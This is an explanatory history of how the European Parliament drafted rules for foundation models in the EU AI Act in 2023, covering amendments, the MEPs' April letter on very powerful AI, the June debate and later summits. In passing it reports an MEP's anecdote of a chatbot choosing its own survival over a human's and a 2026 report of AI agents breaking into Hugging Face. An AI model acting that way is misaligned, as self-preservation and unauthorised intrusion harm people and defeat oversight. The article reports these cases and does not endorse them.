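# How the European Parliament added foundation model rules to the AI Act in 2023

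## The draft AI Act and Parliament's first response to ChatGPT, 2021 to March 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. It has been in force since 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes it as the world's first binding "horizontal" regulation of AI, meaning that one set of rules covers all sectors.

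The 2021 proposal had no rules for the makers of large general AI models. These models are the technology behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. In the spring of 2023, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) added rules for these makers to the draft. They defined a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. In April 2023, the MEPs working on the law also called for a world summit on very powerful AI. The final Act also regulates the makers of such models, but calls the models "general-purpose AI models".

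### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, then amend it separately. Once each has a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, to agree on a single text, which both bodies must approve. The Council fixed its position on the AI Act in December 2022, six months before Parliament adopted its own in June 2023.

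Parliament does most of its work in committees, before the full chamber votes. A committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts a report proposing amendments and leads the negotiations. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for it. The internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) committees handled the AI Act jointly, so it had two co-rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian from the Socialists and Democrats, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew. They had to merge rival amendments into compromise texts that a majority could accept. There were over 3,000 amendments, according to Reuters' *AI vs EU* (2023). Benifei told Reuters, "You have to talk to some 20 MEPs every time."

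### A law that sorts AI by use

The draft sorted AI systems into four levels of risk: minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. The Commission wanted to ban the unacceptable ones, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems could go on the market only if their providers (the companies that develop them) met strict requirements on documentation, oversight and security. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, were subject only to some transparency requirements, and minimal-risk systems to almost none.

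The draft classified systems as high-risk mostly by their use. Annex III listed eight areas, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the administration of justice, and a system counted as high-risk if its "intended purpose" fell within a listed use. The provider stated that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) contrasts software that screens job applicants, which would have strict obligations, with a spam filter, which would not.

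A large language model fits badly into this scheme. The same model can write a poem, draft computer code or rank job applications. The customer chooses the use, and the model's maker need not intend any of these in particular. If legal obligations depend only on intended purpose, the company that trained the model may have none, even though it alone knows what went into the model.

The Commission had hardly considered generative AI when it drafted the Act. *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, an April 2023 Reuters account by Coulter and Mukherjee, counted one mention of the word "chatbot" in the 108-page proposal. The proposal's references to AI-generated content were largely about deepfakes, meaning images or audio that impersonate real people. According to Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, the institute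 and others warned about this gap in the public consultation of August 2021. Uuk has an interest in saying so, but the news service MLex also reported that governments were debating general-purpose systems before ChatGPT came out.

National governments took up general-purpose AI before Parliament did. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested treating it separately in November 2021, and France pursued the question in 2022. The Council was worried about technology that "gets integrated into another system which may become high-risk", in wording quoted in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023). It adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) summarised the position as requiring general-purpose systems that might be used inside high-risk systems to meet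 the high-risk requirements themselves. Critics found the Council's definition vague and feared the liabilities it would create for open-source projects.

The Council left the Commission to decide later how the requirements would apply, through an "implementing act", a binding rule that the Commission could write on its own. Tudorache said the Council had kicked "the can down the road", according to MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023). The media law scholar Natali Helberger and the communication researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos pointed out that Article 4c also let a provider avoid the high-risk provisions by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions.

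### The "complex text" amendments

Parliament's first attempt at the problem predates ChatGPT. It kept the scheme of listed uses and added to the list. On 20 April 2022, *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022) proposed a new heading in Annex III, "Other applications", with two entries. One covered deepfakes of real people. The other covered systems meant to produce, from limited human input, "complex text content" that "would falsely appear to a person to ...", such as news articles, opinion articles, novels, scripts and scientific articles.

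The co-rapporteurs justified both entries by citing the "potential for deception", and called the text generators "AI authors". They added that a high-risk label did not make a system undesirable, and that the Act should not exempt any type of AI in advance, including general-purpose AI. This first version had no exceptions.

Exceptions arrived in the next round, when each co-rapporteur, with colleagues, tabled a version of his own:

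- **Amendment 3237 (Tudorache and colleagues)** spared systems used exclusively for content that a human reviews, provided that a person or company established in the EU "is liable or holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it.
- **Amendment 3238 (Benifei and colleagues)** spared text belonging to an "evidently artistic, creative or fictional and analogous work".

The two versions would have exempted different systems. Only Tudorache's would have exempted a system that a European newspaper uses solely for articles its editors check and take responsibility for. A program that generates novels, sold openly as fiction and read by nobody before publication, would have been exempt only under Benifei's.

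These two amendments are more than five months older than ChatGPT, although commentators in 2023 took them for a reaction to it. Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*, part of a public database of parliamentary records, dates amendment 3237 to 13 June 2022. Parltrack's *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)* gives no date for amendment 3238, but its number directly follows 3237 and Parliament published the two in the same batch. A June date also fits the committees' timetable. They debated the draft report on 11 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*, and PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Discusses AI Act With Agreement in Sight* gave 1 June as the deadline for amendments.

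### The dispute of February 2023

The idea resurfaced in early February 2023, when ChatGPT was in the headlines. The news site Euractiv reported that Parliament's latest draft treated AI-written text that could pass for human as high-risk, unless a human reviewed it and someone was legally liable for it. Amendment 3237 contains the same exception. A compromise draft of 15 February, quoted in *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act* on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, also repeats word for word another part of 3237, on subliminal techniques in research and therapy. So the "last-minute addition" of February was very probably Tudorache's text from the previous June.

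Patrick Grady of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, attacked the amendment in *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage*. Grady wrote that legislators had given in to the latest panic and were about to classify chatbots as high-risk whatever their use. Grady said the rule would cover the writing aid Grammarly, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and a tool that summarises legal briefs, and that providers of some free tools would face expensive compliance work. Grady argued more convincingly that risk depends on how the text is used. Invented content is harmless in a novel but harmful in a scientific journal, so a rule for everything that generates text ignores the differences in risk that the Act was supposed to track. For misinformation, Grady pointed to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

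Aleksandr Tiulkanov, who writes a newsletter on AI regulation, looked up the amendments and responded in *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*. Tiulkanov argued that they covered only output that falsely appears to be human, and that a person typing into ChatGPT knows a machine is replying. ChatGPT also doesn't publish anything by itself, since the user reads the answer and decides what to do with it. On this reading, the amendments clearly did not cover ChatGPT or Grammarly.

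Tiulkanov was right that Grady had overlooked the exceptions, but "plainly" is too strong. The person deceived by the text could be a reader of the finished article rather than the person who asked for it. Tudorache's exception also applied only to systems used exclusively for reviewed content with a responsible publisher in the EU, and nobody could promise that ChatGPT would be used only that way. One reader replied to Tiulkanov that companies would soon build automated products that ran such models in the background without a human checking each output. Much everyday chatbot use probably fell outside the amendments, but it is much less clear whether chatbot providers did, and they would have had to certify the systems.

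Under the draft, the Commission could add new uses to the high-risk list, but only within the eight areas of Annex III. Tiulkanov objected that a ninth area, called "Other applications", would remove that limit and let the Commission extend the law almost anywhere without Parliament or the Council.

The listing also met resistance inside Parliament. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the centre-right European People's Party, said it "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023).

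OpenAI had already objected privately in 2022. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported this in TIME in June 2023, using documents the magazine had obtained under freedom of information rules. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. That September, the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT, but it acknowledged that customers might use the model in high-risk ways. It warned that the amendment on text that falsely appears human could "inadvertently" cover its models, and recommended scrapping it. OpenAI argued that it would be enough to label AI-generated content and tell users they were dealing with a machine.

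The text that Parliament adopted in June 2023 no longer included the listing. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The documents prove what OpenAI wanted, but they are weaker evidence that it caused the change, since the white paper went to the Commission and the Council and not to Parliament, where Voss and others had their own reasons to oppose the listing. Microsoft and Google were also lobbying in the same direction. The white paper does count against Tiulkanov's reading, because it shows that OpenAI, the company with the most at stake, thought the wording might well cover its models.

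### From a listed use to duties for model makers

By mid-February, the more telling criticism was that the listing did not address how generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, differs from the systems the Act was written for. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* that generative AI is not built for a particular context and is so easy to use that it spreads on an enormous scale.

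A law based on intended use then either acts too late or over-regulates. If the high-risk duties begin only when somebody puts the model to a high-risk use, biased or unlawfully collected training data has by then passed into every product built on the model.1Applying the duties to every model that might have a high-risk use would mean applying them to all of them. Helberger and Diakopoulos also thought the February text was wrong to treat generative AI as a problem of authenticity, because factual errors, privacy, cybersecurity and over-reliance might matter more.

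They proposed a separate "general-risk" category with tailored duties, plus regular monitoring for systemic risks, modelled on the Digital Services Act. They also wanted regulators to check the contracts between providers and users, because companies such as OpenAI were already deciding through their terms of use which applications were too risky.

Tudorache was not yet thinking along these lines, at least in public. In February he told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth and called it "another discussion". This sits oddly with the compromise text of the same month, unless he meant that listing one deceptive use was as far as Parliament would go. The file was stuck in any case. A five-hour meeting on 13 February, which MEPs had hoped would produce a deal, ended without one. (eco's *Highlights from the Past Weeks*, from a German internet industry association,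 puts the meeting on 15 February and adds that the negotiators got through only half the agenda.)

Not everyone wanted Parliament to go further. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, told MEPs on 2 March, "We're not going to regulate this, because it's a specific application." He said there would be a different one tomorrow. Five days later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned at a Parliament event against adapting legislation "to the latest fad". The co-rapporteurs produced a rule for the whole class of models, which is much less open to that complaint than a rule for ChatGPT would have been.

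They presented their draft on 14 March 2023. It defined a general-purpose AI system as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The Council had asked what functions the provider intended. This definition looked instead at how the system was made and what it could do, so a provider could not leave the category by rewriting its instructions. News reports and summaries from the time give the main duties:

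| Who | What the March draft required |
| --- | --- |
| Provider of a general-purpose system, whatever its eventual use | Design, test and analyse it in line with risk-management requirements first written for high-risk systems; submit to external audits of performance, predictability, safety and interpretability; find and reduce bias in the training data; document the risks it cannot remove; assess possible misuse |
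| The same provider, when a customer builds the system into a high-risk product | Accept certain contract terms, such as supplying the customer with particular information |
| Company that builds the system into a high-risk product | Obtain certification, much as for a purpose-built high-risk system |
| Company that substantially modifies a general-purpose system before distributing or deploying it | Take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system |

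The draft also provided for common benchmarks for measuring compliance, which Raiffeisen Bank International's *AI Act and ChatGPT* describes as a cost-effective means of guidance and measurement. Meyer thought the rules would clearly apply to OpenAI's GPT-4, released that same day, and presumably to Microsoft, which built on OpenAI's models.

By this point, Parliament and the Council both wanted obligations for general-purpose AI, and Meyer judged that they roughly agreed. But the Council would have let the Commission specify the obligations later, while the co-rapporteurs wanted them in the law itself.

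The March draft applied requirements from the high-risk class to general-purpose systems without clearly classifying them as high-risk, and on 22 March Reuters still called it unclear whether they were. By May 2023, MEPs had adapted the draft's definition of these systems to define the foundation models covered by a new Article 28b. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the May version, which changed "system" to "model" and added "distinctive" before "tasks".

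## The April 2023 letter and what MEPs said about AI risk

On 17 April 2023, a month after the co-rapporteurs presented their draft on general-purpose AI, twelve MEPs working on the AI Act published an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. They wrote that AI was advancing faster and less predictably than policymakers had expected. The Act dealt with "specific high-risk use-cases", and they now believed the EU also needed "a complementary set of preliminary rules" for powerful general-purpose systems. Critics had been making this point since February, and the MEPs now publicly agreed with them.

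### What the MEPs asked for

The only promise the MEPs made in the letter was about their own work. They were "determined to provide, within the framework of the AI Act", rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", to steer "very powerful artificial intelligence" in a human-centric, safe and trustworthy direction. They didn't define "very powerful", so a reader could take it to mean ChatGPT or a system that did not exist yet.

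The rest of the letter consisted of requests to others. The MEPs called on Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a "high-level global Summit" where governments would agree on preliminary principles for the "development, control, and deployment" of very powerful AI. They wanted the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum of European commissioners and American cabinet members, to settle a preliminary agenda at its next meeting. They added that Parliament and the US Congress had to be involved if the principles were to become regulation.

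The MEPs asked democratic countries to reflect on possible systems of governance, oversight, "co-creation" and support. They asked other countries, "including non-democratic ones", for restraint and responsibility. This division is odd because OpenAI is American, yet the MEPs did not ask any democracy for restraint.

The MEPs had a longer list of requests for companies and laboratories. They wanted them to work much harder on making their models safe, to be more open with regulators, and to "maintain control over the evolution" of the AI they were building. These requests had no deadline or penalty.

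The signatories came from five of Parliament's seven political groups:

| Group | Signatories |
| --- | --- |
| European People's Party (EPP) | Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune, shadow rapporteurs; Eva Maydell, rapporteur for the industry committee's opinion on the Act |
| Socialists and Democrats | Brando Benifei, co-rapporteur; Petar Vitanov, shadow rapporteur |
| Renew | Dragoş Tudorache, co-rapporteur; Svenja Hahn, shadow rapporteur |
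| Greens/EFA | Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak, shadow rapporteurs; Marcel Kolaja, rapporteur for the culture committee's opinion |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | Kosma Złotowski and Rob Rooken, shadow rapporteurs |

Nobody from The Left or the far-right group Identity and Democracy (ID) signed. Despite the letter's title, Parliament as a whole had not voted on it. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit* correctly described it as an initiative of the co-rapporteurs and several shadow rapporteurs. However, Khushi wrote in a two-sentence report for Reuters that "The EU Parliament" had called for the summit.

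### The pause letter and the charge of alarmism

The MEPs were partly answering the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

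The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI output and liability for harm. The passages that drew the most attention were questions, including whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

The MEPs wrote that they shared "some of the concerns" in the pause letter but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", without specifying which. They said they agreed with the letter's "core message", which they described as a need for "significant political attention". This is a generous summary, because the letter's central demand was a pause, and the MEPs neither endorsed it nor offered a substitute. They repeated a milder version of the worry about control, warning that inaction could widen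 the gap between AI's development and "our ability to steer it".

Several news reports blurred these distinctions. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post quoted the MEPs as wanting "significant political action", a stronger commitment than the "attention" in the published text. Khushi's earlier report quoted the word correctly. TNW attributed the phrase "unnecessarily alarmist" to the MEPs, but it isn't in the letter and seems to come from a tweet by Tudorache. European Interest made a larger error by reporting that the MEPs supported the six-month halt.

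Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, did not mind the criticism. "They can think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing," he told Reuters, adding that he was "delighted" by the MEPs' reply. The institute had lobbied for the Act to cover models such as GPT-4, and the MEPs were promising that it would.

Tegmark gave a fuller answer on 27 April in *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?*, an online discussion published by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. He argued that people who don't work on a technology tend to think it is further away than it is. A famous physicist had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and Tegmark said Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next day. Many AI researchers had likewise expected machines to need another 30 to 50 years to match people at all tasks, but language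 had turned out to be much easier than they thought.

Tegmark also argued that a danger need not be certain to deserve attention. He cited a survey in which, "roughly speaking", half of AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 per cent or more. If half the engineers who built an aeroplane gave it those odds of crashing, he said, passengers would want to talk about it before boarding. He conceded that nobody could be sure and that GPT-4 itself was not going to wipe anyone out, but he was concerned about what would follow it.

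The nuclear example shows that experts can be badly wrong about timing, but not that this particular danger is real, and the survey measures only opinion. Still, both are fair replies to anyone who thought the subject too far-fetched to discuss. The MEPs had not given reasons for the word "alarmist" that he could have answered more directly.

### From "Big Brother" to foundation models

In February, two months before the letter, Tudorache told Reuters, "I am more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator," according to Coulter and Mukherjee. He was thinking of data security.

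By late April he had come to support covering generative AI in the Act, and was "positively surprised" at how easily the groups had agreed on rules for foundation models. Hahn called the compromise "innovation-friendly". She said some people had wanted to ban ChatGPT or class it as high-risk, but MEPs had settled on requirements for transparency and quality instead.

Tudorache had clearly changed his mind about what the law should cover, but there is less evidence that he had changed his mind about the dangers. On the day of the letter, he and Benifei also proposed requiring companies to disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. In late May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, threatened to leave the EU if it "overregulated". Tudorache replied that the new provisions "relate mainly to transparency" and saw no reason for a company to shy away from that, according to ThePrint's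 *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash*.

Van Sparrentak was blunter and said MEPs "shouldn't let ourselves be blackmailed by American companies". She said that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data governance, transparency, safety and security, its systems were not fit for the European market. Neither she nor Tudorache justified the rules as protection against a model that escapes its makers' control.

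### The debate of 13 June 2023

Parliament debated the Act in Strasbourg the day before its plenary vote, and all twelve signatories spoke. The verbatim record, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), shows how each described the risks two months after the letter.

Benifei opened in Italian, describing a stream of alarms about the extinction of humanity by "sentient algorithms", often from the same big technology companies that feared what they had created. He said Europe had meanwhile been working on a response to risks "that already exist, not the hypothetical future ones" (translated). He named discrimination and illegal content as risks of systems like ChatGPT, and also mentioned the environmental impact of training.

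Tudorache, speaking English, sounded more dramatic. "We are facing a turning point in history," he said, and he thought it had taken "a powerful chatbot" to alert the world's leaders to it. But his examples were similar to those from February: "We don't want mass surveillance. We don't want social scoring." On foundation models, he mentioned duties of diligence about the content they generate and transparency about copyrighted training material.

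Hahn said in German that opportunity and risk "always lie in the application" (translated). Face recognition is useful for unlocking a phone, she said, but has no place in the surveillance of public spaces. This is hard to reconcile with the premise of the letter she had signed, that a law about particular uses was not enough. She still backed quality standards for general-purpose AI and opposed only bans and a high-risk label.

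Voss, also in German, complained of "often fear-driven proposals" (translated). He said the Commission's 2020 white paper had promised an "ecosystem of excellence" alongside an "ecosystem of trust", and that only the trust was left. He asked how Europe could catch up with the world's leaders in AI that way. His emphasis later changed. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Voss was accusing the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI and said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he wanted.

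The two Green shadow rapporteurs concentrated on rights. Van Sparrentak warned of cameras that follow people everywhere and of software that uses people's neighbourhoods or their parents' jobs to predict whether they will commit fraud. She wanted binding limits for large models such as ChatGPT instead of self-regulation, arguing that discriminatory data and disinformation that go into a system also come out of it. Lagodinsky said the limit is reached where AI endangers fundamental rights, discriminates or damages the environment. He described the compromise as "technology realism" (translated from German), between pessimism and optimism.

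Maydell looked further ahead, telling colleagues in English that they should not be "playing Whac-A-Mole or regulating the next big thing". She wanted guardrails that would last at least a couple of years, and a global framework to deal with "existing and looming concerns". Złotowski, speaking in Polish, also asked for a global partnership, and he wanted rules soon so that people could control and understand AI, which was about as close as any signatory came to the letter's language about control.

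The Left had not signed the letter, and Kateřina Konečná, speaking for the group in Czech, raised different objections, none of them about ChatGPT. She argued that the text would not automatically treat AI as high-risk when it helped decide who gets a school place or a job, or who gets fired. She also said it would allow employers to use AI to monitor workers without their consent, which she called a "corporate dystopia" (translated). She would not support the text without changes.

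The speakers who took extinction or loss of control most seriously were not signatories either:

- **Milan Uhrík**, a Slovak member outside the groups, said in Slovak that a student had asked Microsoft's chatbot to choose between its own survival and a human's, and that it had chosen its own. He went on to ask who would go to prison if a self-driving car killed somebody.
- **Alexandra Geese**, a German Green, used the same survey and the same aeroplane comparison as Tegmark, but then turned to disinformation.
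- **Elżbieta Kruk** of the ECR said in Polish, "We cannot risk losing control of our civilisation" (translated), which is almost the pause letter's own wording.
- **Francesca Donato**, an Italian outside the groups, said in Italian that the risk of AI developing out of control remained an open question, and cited the call for a moratorium.
- **Barry Andrews**, an Irish member of Renew, cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on AI as an existential threat, yet concluded that the law should focus on "the intended use of the technology".

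The remedies Kruk named were bans on social scoring and subliminal manipulation, and labels on AI-generated content. These might protect people from the misuse of AI, but they would do little to address the fear that a laboratory could lose control of a model.

### Did the letter and the speeches fit together?

The June debate differed from the April letter partly because it was about the whole Act, and its sharpest dispute was over facial recognition. The EPP wanted to let police use it live in public places to find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks and pursue serious criminals, and many speakers spent their time on that. A member who talked about surveillance may still have cared about powerful models.

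"Control" in the letter can also be read in a fairly ordinary sense. The MEPs wrote of society's ability to steer AI and never claimed that a machine might take over. Transparency about how companies build their models and a duty to reduce discrimination both give public authorities some of that ability. On this reading, the rules in Article 28b delivered a modest first part of what the letter promised.

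Benifei's June speech is harder to reconcile with the April letter. The letter he signed warned that inaction would leave "the door open for more challenging future scenarios", but in June he presented Parliament's work as a response to existing risks and set the hypothetical ones aside. A world summit on controlling very powerful AI is hard to justify without some concern about future risks. In April, Tegmark had rejected the choice between existing and future risks, comparing it to refusing to discuss climate change because it distracts from traffic accidents.

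The signatories probably wanted the same rules for different reasons. Voss disliked laws driven by fear and van Sparrentak wanted firm limits on technology companies, but both could sign a text that left "very powerful AI" undefined. This brought together a broad coalition behind rules for foundation models, but provided a much weaker basis for deciding what a summit should discuss.

### What became of the summit

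A spokesperson for von der Leyen had no immediate comment on the letter. The MEPs had wanted officials to agree on an agenda at the Trade and Technology Council meeting, which took place in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023. The AI section of USTR's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) does not mention a summit. Officials decided instead to give generative AI "special emphasis" in an existing joint programme on measuring AI risk. They also published a list of 65 AI terms and said the work would complement the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries' talks on AI.

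In Luleå, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, announced that the EU and the US would draft a voluntary code of conduct to cover the years before the AI Act took effect, Associated Press (2023) reported. The two sides planned to present it to G7 leaders as a joint proposal and then invite companies to sign up, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct* (2023). The plan resembled the "governing principles" the MEPs had asked for, but did not include the meeting of world leaders. In the June debate, Benifei welcomed the code but warned that it could not replace binding rules.

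In June 2023, while in Washington for talks with Biden, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that the UK would host the first major global summit on AI safety (Dods Political Intelligence, *Unlocking innovation*, 2024). It took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Von der Leyen attended, but Biden sent Vice President Kamala Harris (Taylor Wessing, 2023). Representatives of China also came. The MEPs had called their proposed summit "global" without saying whom to invite. Tegmark had said in April that he was "all for" a meeting of European and American leaders, but he thought somebody would have to engage China as well.

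The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed to identify the dangers of AI and develop strategies across borders, according to Burness Paull's *AI safety summit what next for this commitment to collaboration* (2023). These commitments overlap with what the MEPs wanted, but there is no clear evidence that the MEPs' letter led to them. The British government, in its statement to UK Parliament (2023), presented the summit as "what the UK has achieved". The MEPs' letter came before Sunak's announcement, but so did the pause letter and many other warnings, so the timing doesn't prove that the MEPs' letter had an influence.

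After the Bletchley summit, governments met again in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, with Geneva planned for 2027, according to *AI Safety Summit 2023* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The later titles left out "Safety". The Paris meeting was called the "AI Action Summit" and the New Delhi meeting the "AI Impact Summit".

By 2026 von der Leyen was asking for much of what the MEPs had wanted from her. At the G7 in June, days after American authorities had forced the AI company Anthropic to block access to its latest models, she said that the US and the EU "need to be strong partners in AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. In September she took a position arguably closer to the pause letter than anything the MEPs had signed. She called for pacing the development of the most advanced models and promised closer work on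 safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

The US government was the main obstacle to an agreement. President Donald Trump had dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", and his administration opposed international regulation, arguing that it would harm innovation. Henna Virkkunen, who had spoken in the June 2023 debate as a Finnish MEP and now ran the Commission's technology policy, promised in the autumn to keep seeking an agreement despite US opposition. Uuk adds that the EU backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

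EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, stressed international cooperation on AI governance and said they would discuss AI again in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Later that month, the Commission renewed its push for a global pact, hoping that the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress had weakened Trump. Virkkunen was pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Von der Leyen said that working with Congress was a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. The MEPs had called the involvement of Congress "critical" in 2023, but there was still no pact for Congress to turn into law.

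## How Article 28b was drafted and what it required

When twelve MEPs promised rules for foundation models in their letter of 17 April 2023, they already had a draft of most of them. *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), dated 14 April, contained a new Article 28b with the "obligations of the provider of a foundational model". On 13 April, Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) had reported that the law would clearly cover the models behind products like ChatGPT, but that it was unclear how.

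### The draft of 14 April

Under the draft, a provider had to meet the article's requirements before its model went on the market. The requirements applied whether the provider sold the model on its own, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it as open source. The provider had to reduce foreseeable risks, examine its training data, have independent experts help test the model, write documentation and register the model in an EU database.

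Before another company could build on the model, the provider also had to collect that company's contact details, a copy of an identity document, any trade register number and a promise to use the model lawfully. After release, the provider had to check random samples of customers to see how they were actually using the model. If it found a serious incident or a breach of EU law, it had to notify the authorities of the country where the incident happened.

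These checks addressed a weakness in a law based on intended use. However, they would have been a lot of work for a company with many thousands of business customers, and nearly impossible for an open-source developer whose model anyone can download.

The draft came a day after a policy brief in which researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere opposed exempting the original developers of general-purpose AI. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 signatories. They argued that companies further down the chain lack the access and resources to fix problems that arise when a developer collects data and designs a model. They also wanted to stop developers from using a standard legal disclaimer to hand over all responsibility. Mehtab Khan of Yale, who co-wrote the brief, gave Hendrix the example of a model that imitates musicians without paying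 them. She said regulating that would require looking at how the company gathered its data and on what licence terms.

The MEPs agreed with the brief on this point but wanted to cover fewer systems. The researchers wanted a broad category and thought the Council's definition was a good model for it. Sarah Myers West of AI Now mentioned Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, as an example of general-purpose AI. Parliament applied Article 28b only to foundation models and excluded systems that "cannot be adapted for a wide range of tasks", so the article would probably not have covered Rekognition, although many of its uses could have been high-risk.

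### Eleven days of bargaining

Coulter and Mukherjee interviewed four MEPs and two other people close to the talks, and reported that a small group worked out the rules in 11 days and reached a deal on 27 April. They wrote that Tudorache and Benifei proposed on 17 April that companies disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. However, the draft of 14 April already required providers of generative AI to "document and disclose the use of training data protected under copyright law". The co-rapporteurs had probably written the duty beforehand and put it to the other groups on the 17th. The negotiators reached an agreement and made some important changes during the 11 days, but the basic design of the article was older.

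Voss wanted to go further and make companies ask rights holders for permission before using their work. This would have let an author refuse in advance, whereas disclosure only lets an author find out afterwards that a company has used a book, and then perhaps negotiate or sue. MEPs rejected his proposal as too restrictive for a young industry. They also did not change copyright law, so the article did not settle whether training on protected work without permission was legal.

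Negotiators had planned to confirm a deal on 19 April, but spent the meeting on technical questions about general-purpose AI, according to Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023), and the committees had to postpone their vote planned for 26 April. Some MEPs had favoured a separate law for such systems, Agence Europe reported. The only significant last-minute change to this part of the Act would require developers of generative AI to respect EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, according to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

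MEPs also chose not to class foundation models as high-risk, and said so in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. In another recital, they explained that they were relying on companies' internal assessments because few people had the expertise to certify such models and methods for outside audits were "still under development". The duties were still binding, and providers who broke them faced fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of annual turnover, whichever was higher, according to Digital Watch's *EU Parliament finalises text of AI Act ahead of key committee vote* (2023).

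### Duties for every foundation model

The European Parliament adopted its version of Article 28b on 14 June 2023, as Amendment 399 to the Commission's proposal. The article imposed seven duties on every foundation model provider, plus a record-keeping rule.

**Risks.** A provider had to demonstrate that it had identified and reduced "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It had to do this before and during development, and to document the risks it could not remove. MEPs set no limit on how much risk could remain. If a company found that its model wrote convincing fraudulent emails and could not reliably prevent this, it would have had to document the risk but could probably still have released the model, unless a regulator decided that the model was not safe enough under the article's separate rule on safety.

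Article 28b required providers to use only datasets covered by "appropriate data governance measures", which included checking the sources for suitability and possible bias. A dataset taken from much of the public web is too large for anyone to read in full, so in practice providers would have had to sample and filter it. The article did not specify how much sampling or filtering was enough.

Article 28b required foundation models to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout their life. Interpretability means that people can understand how a model arrives at its output. It was a demanding requirement in 2023, and MEPs acknowledged in a recital that the workings of many AI systems are "difficult for humans to understand".

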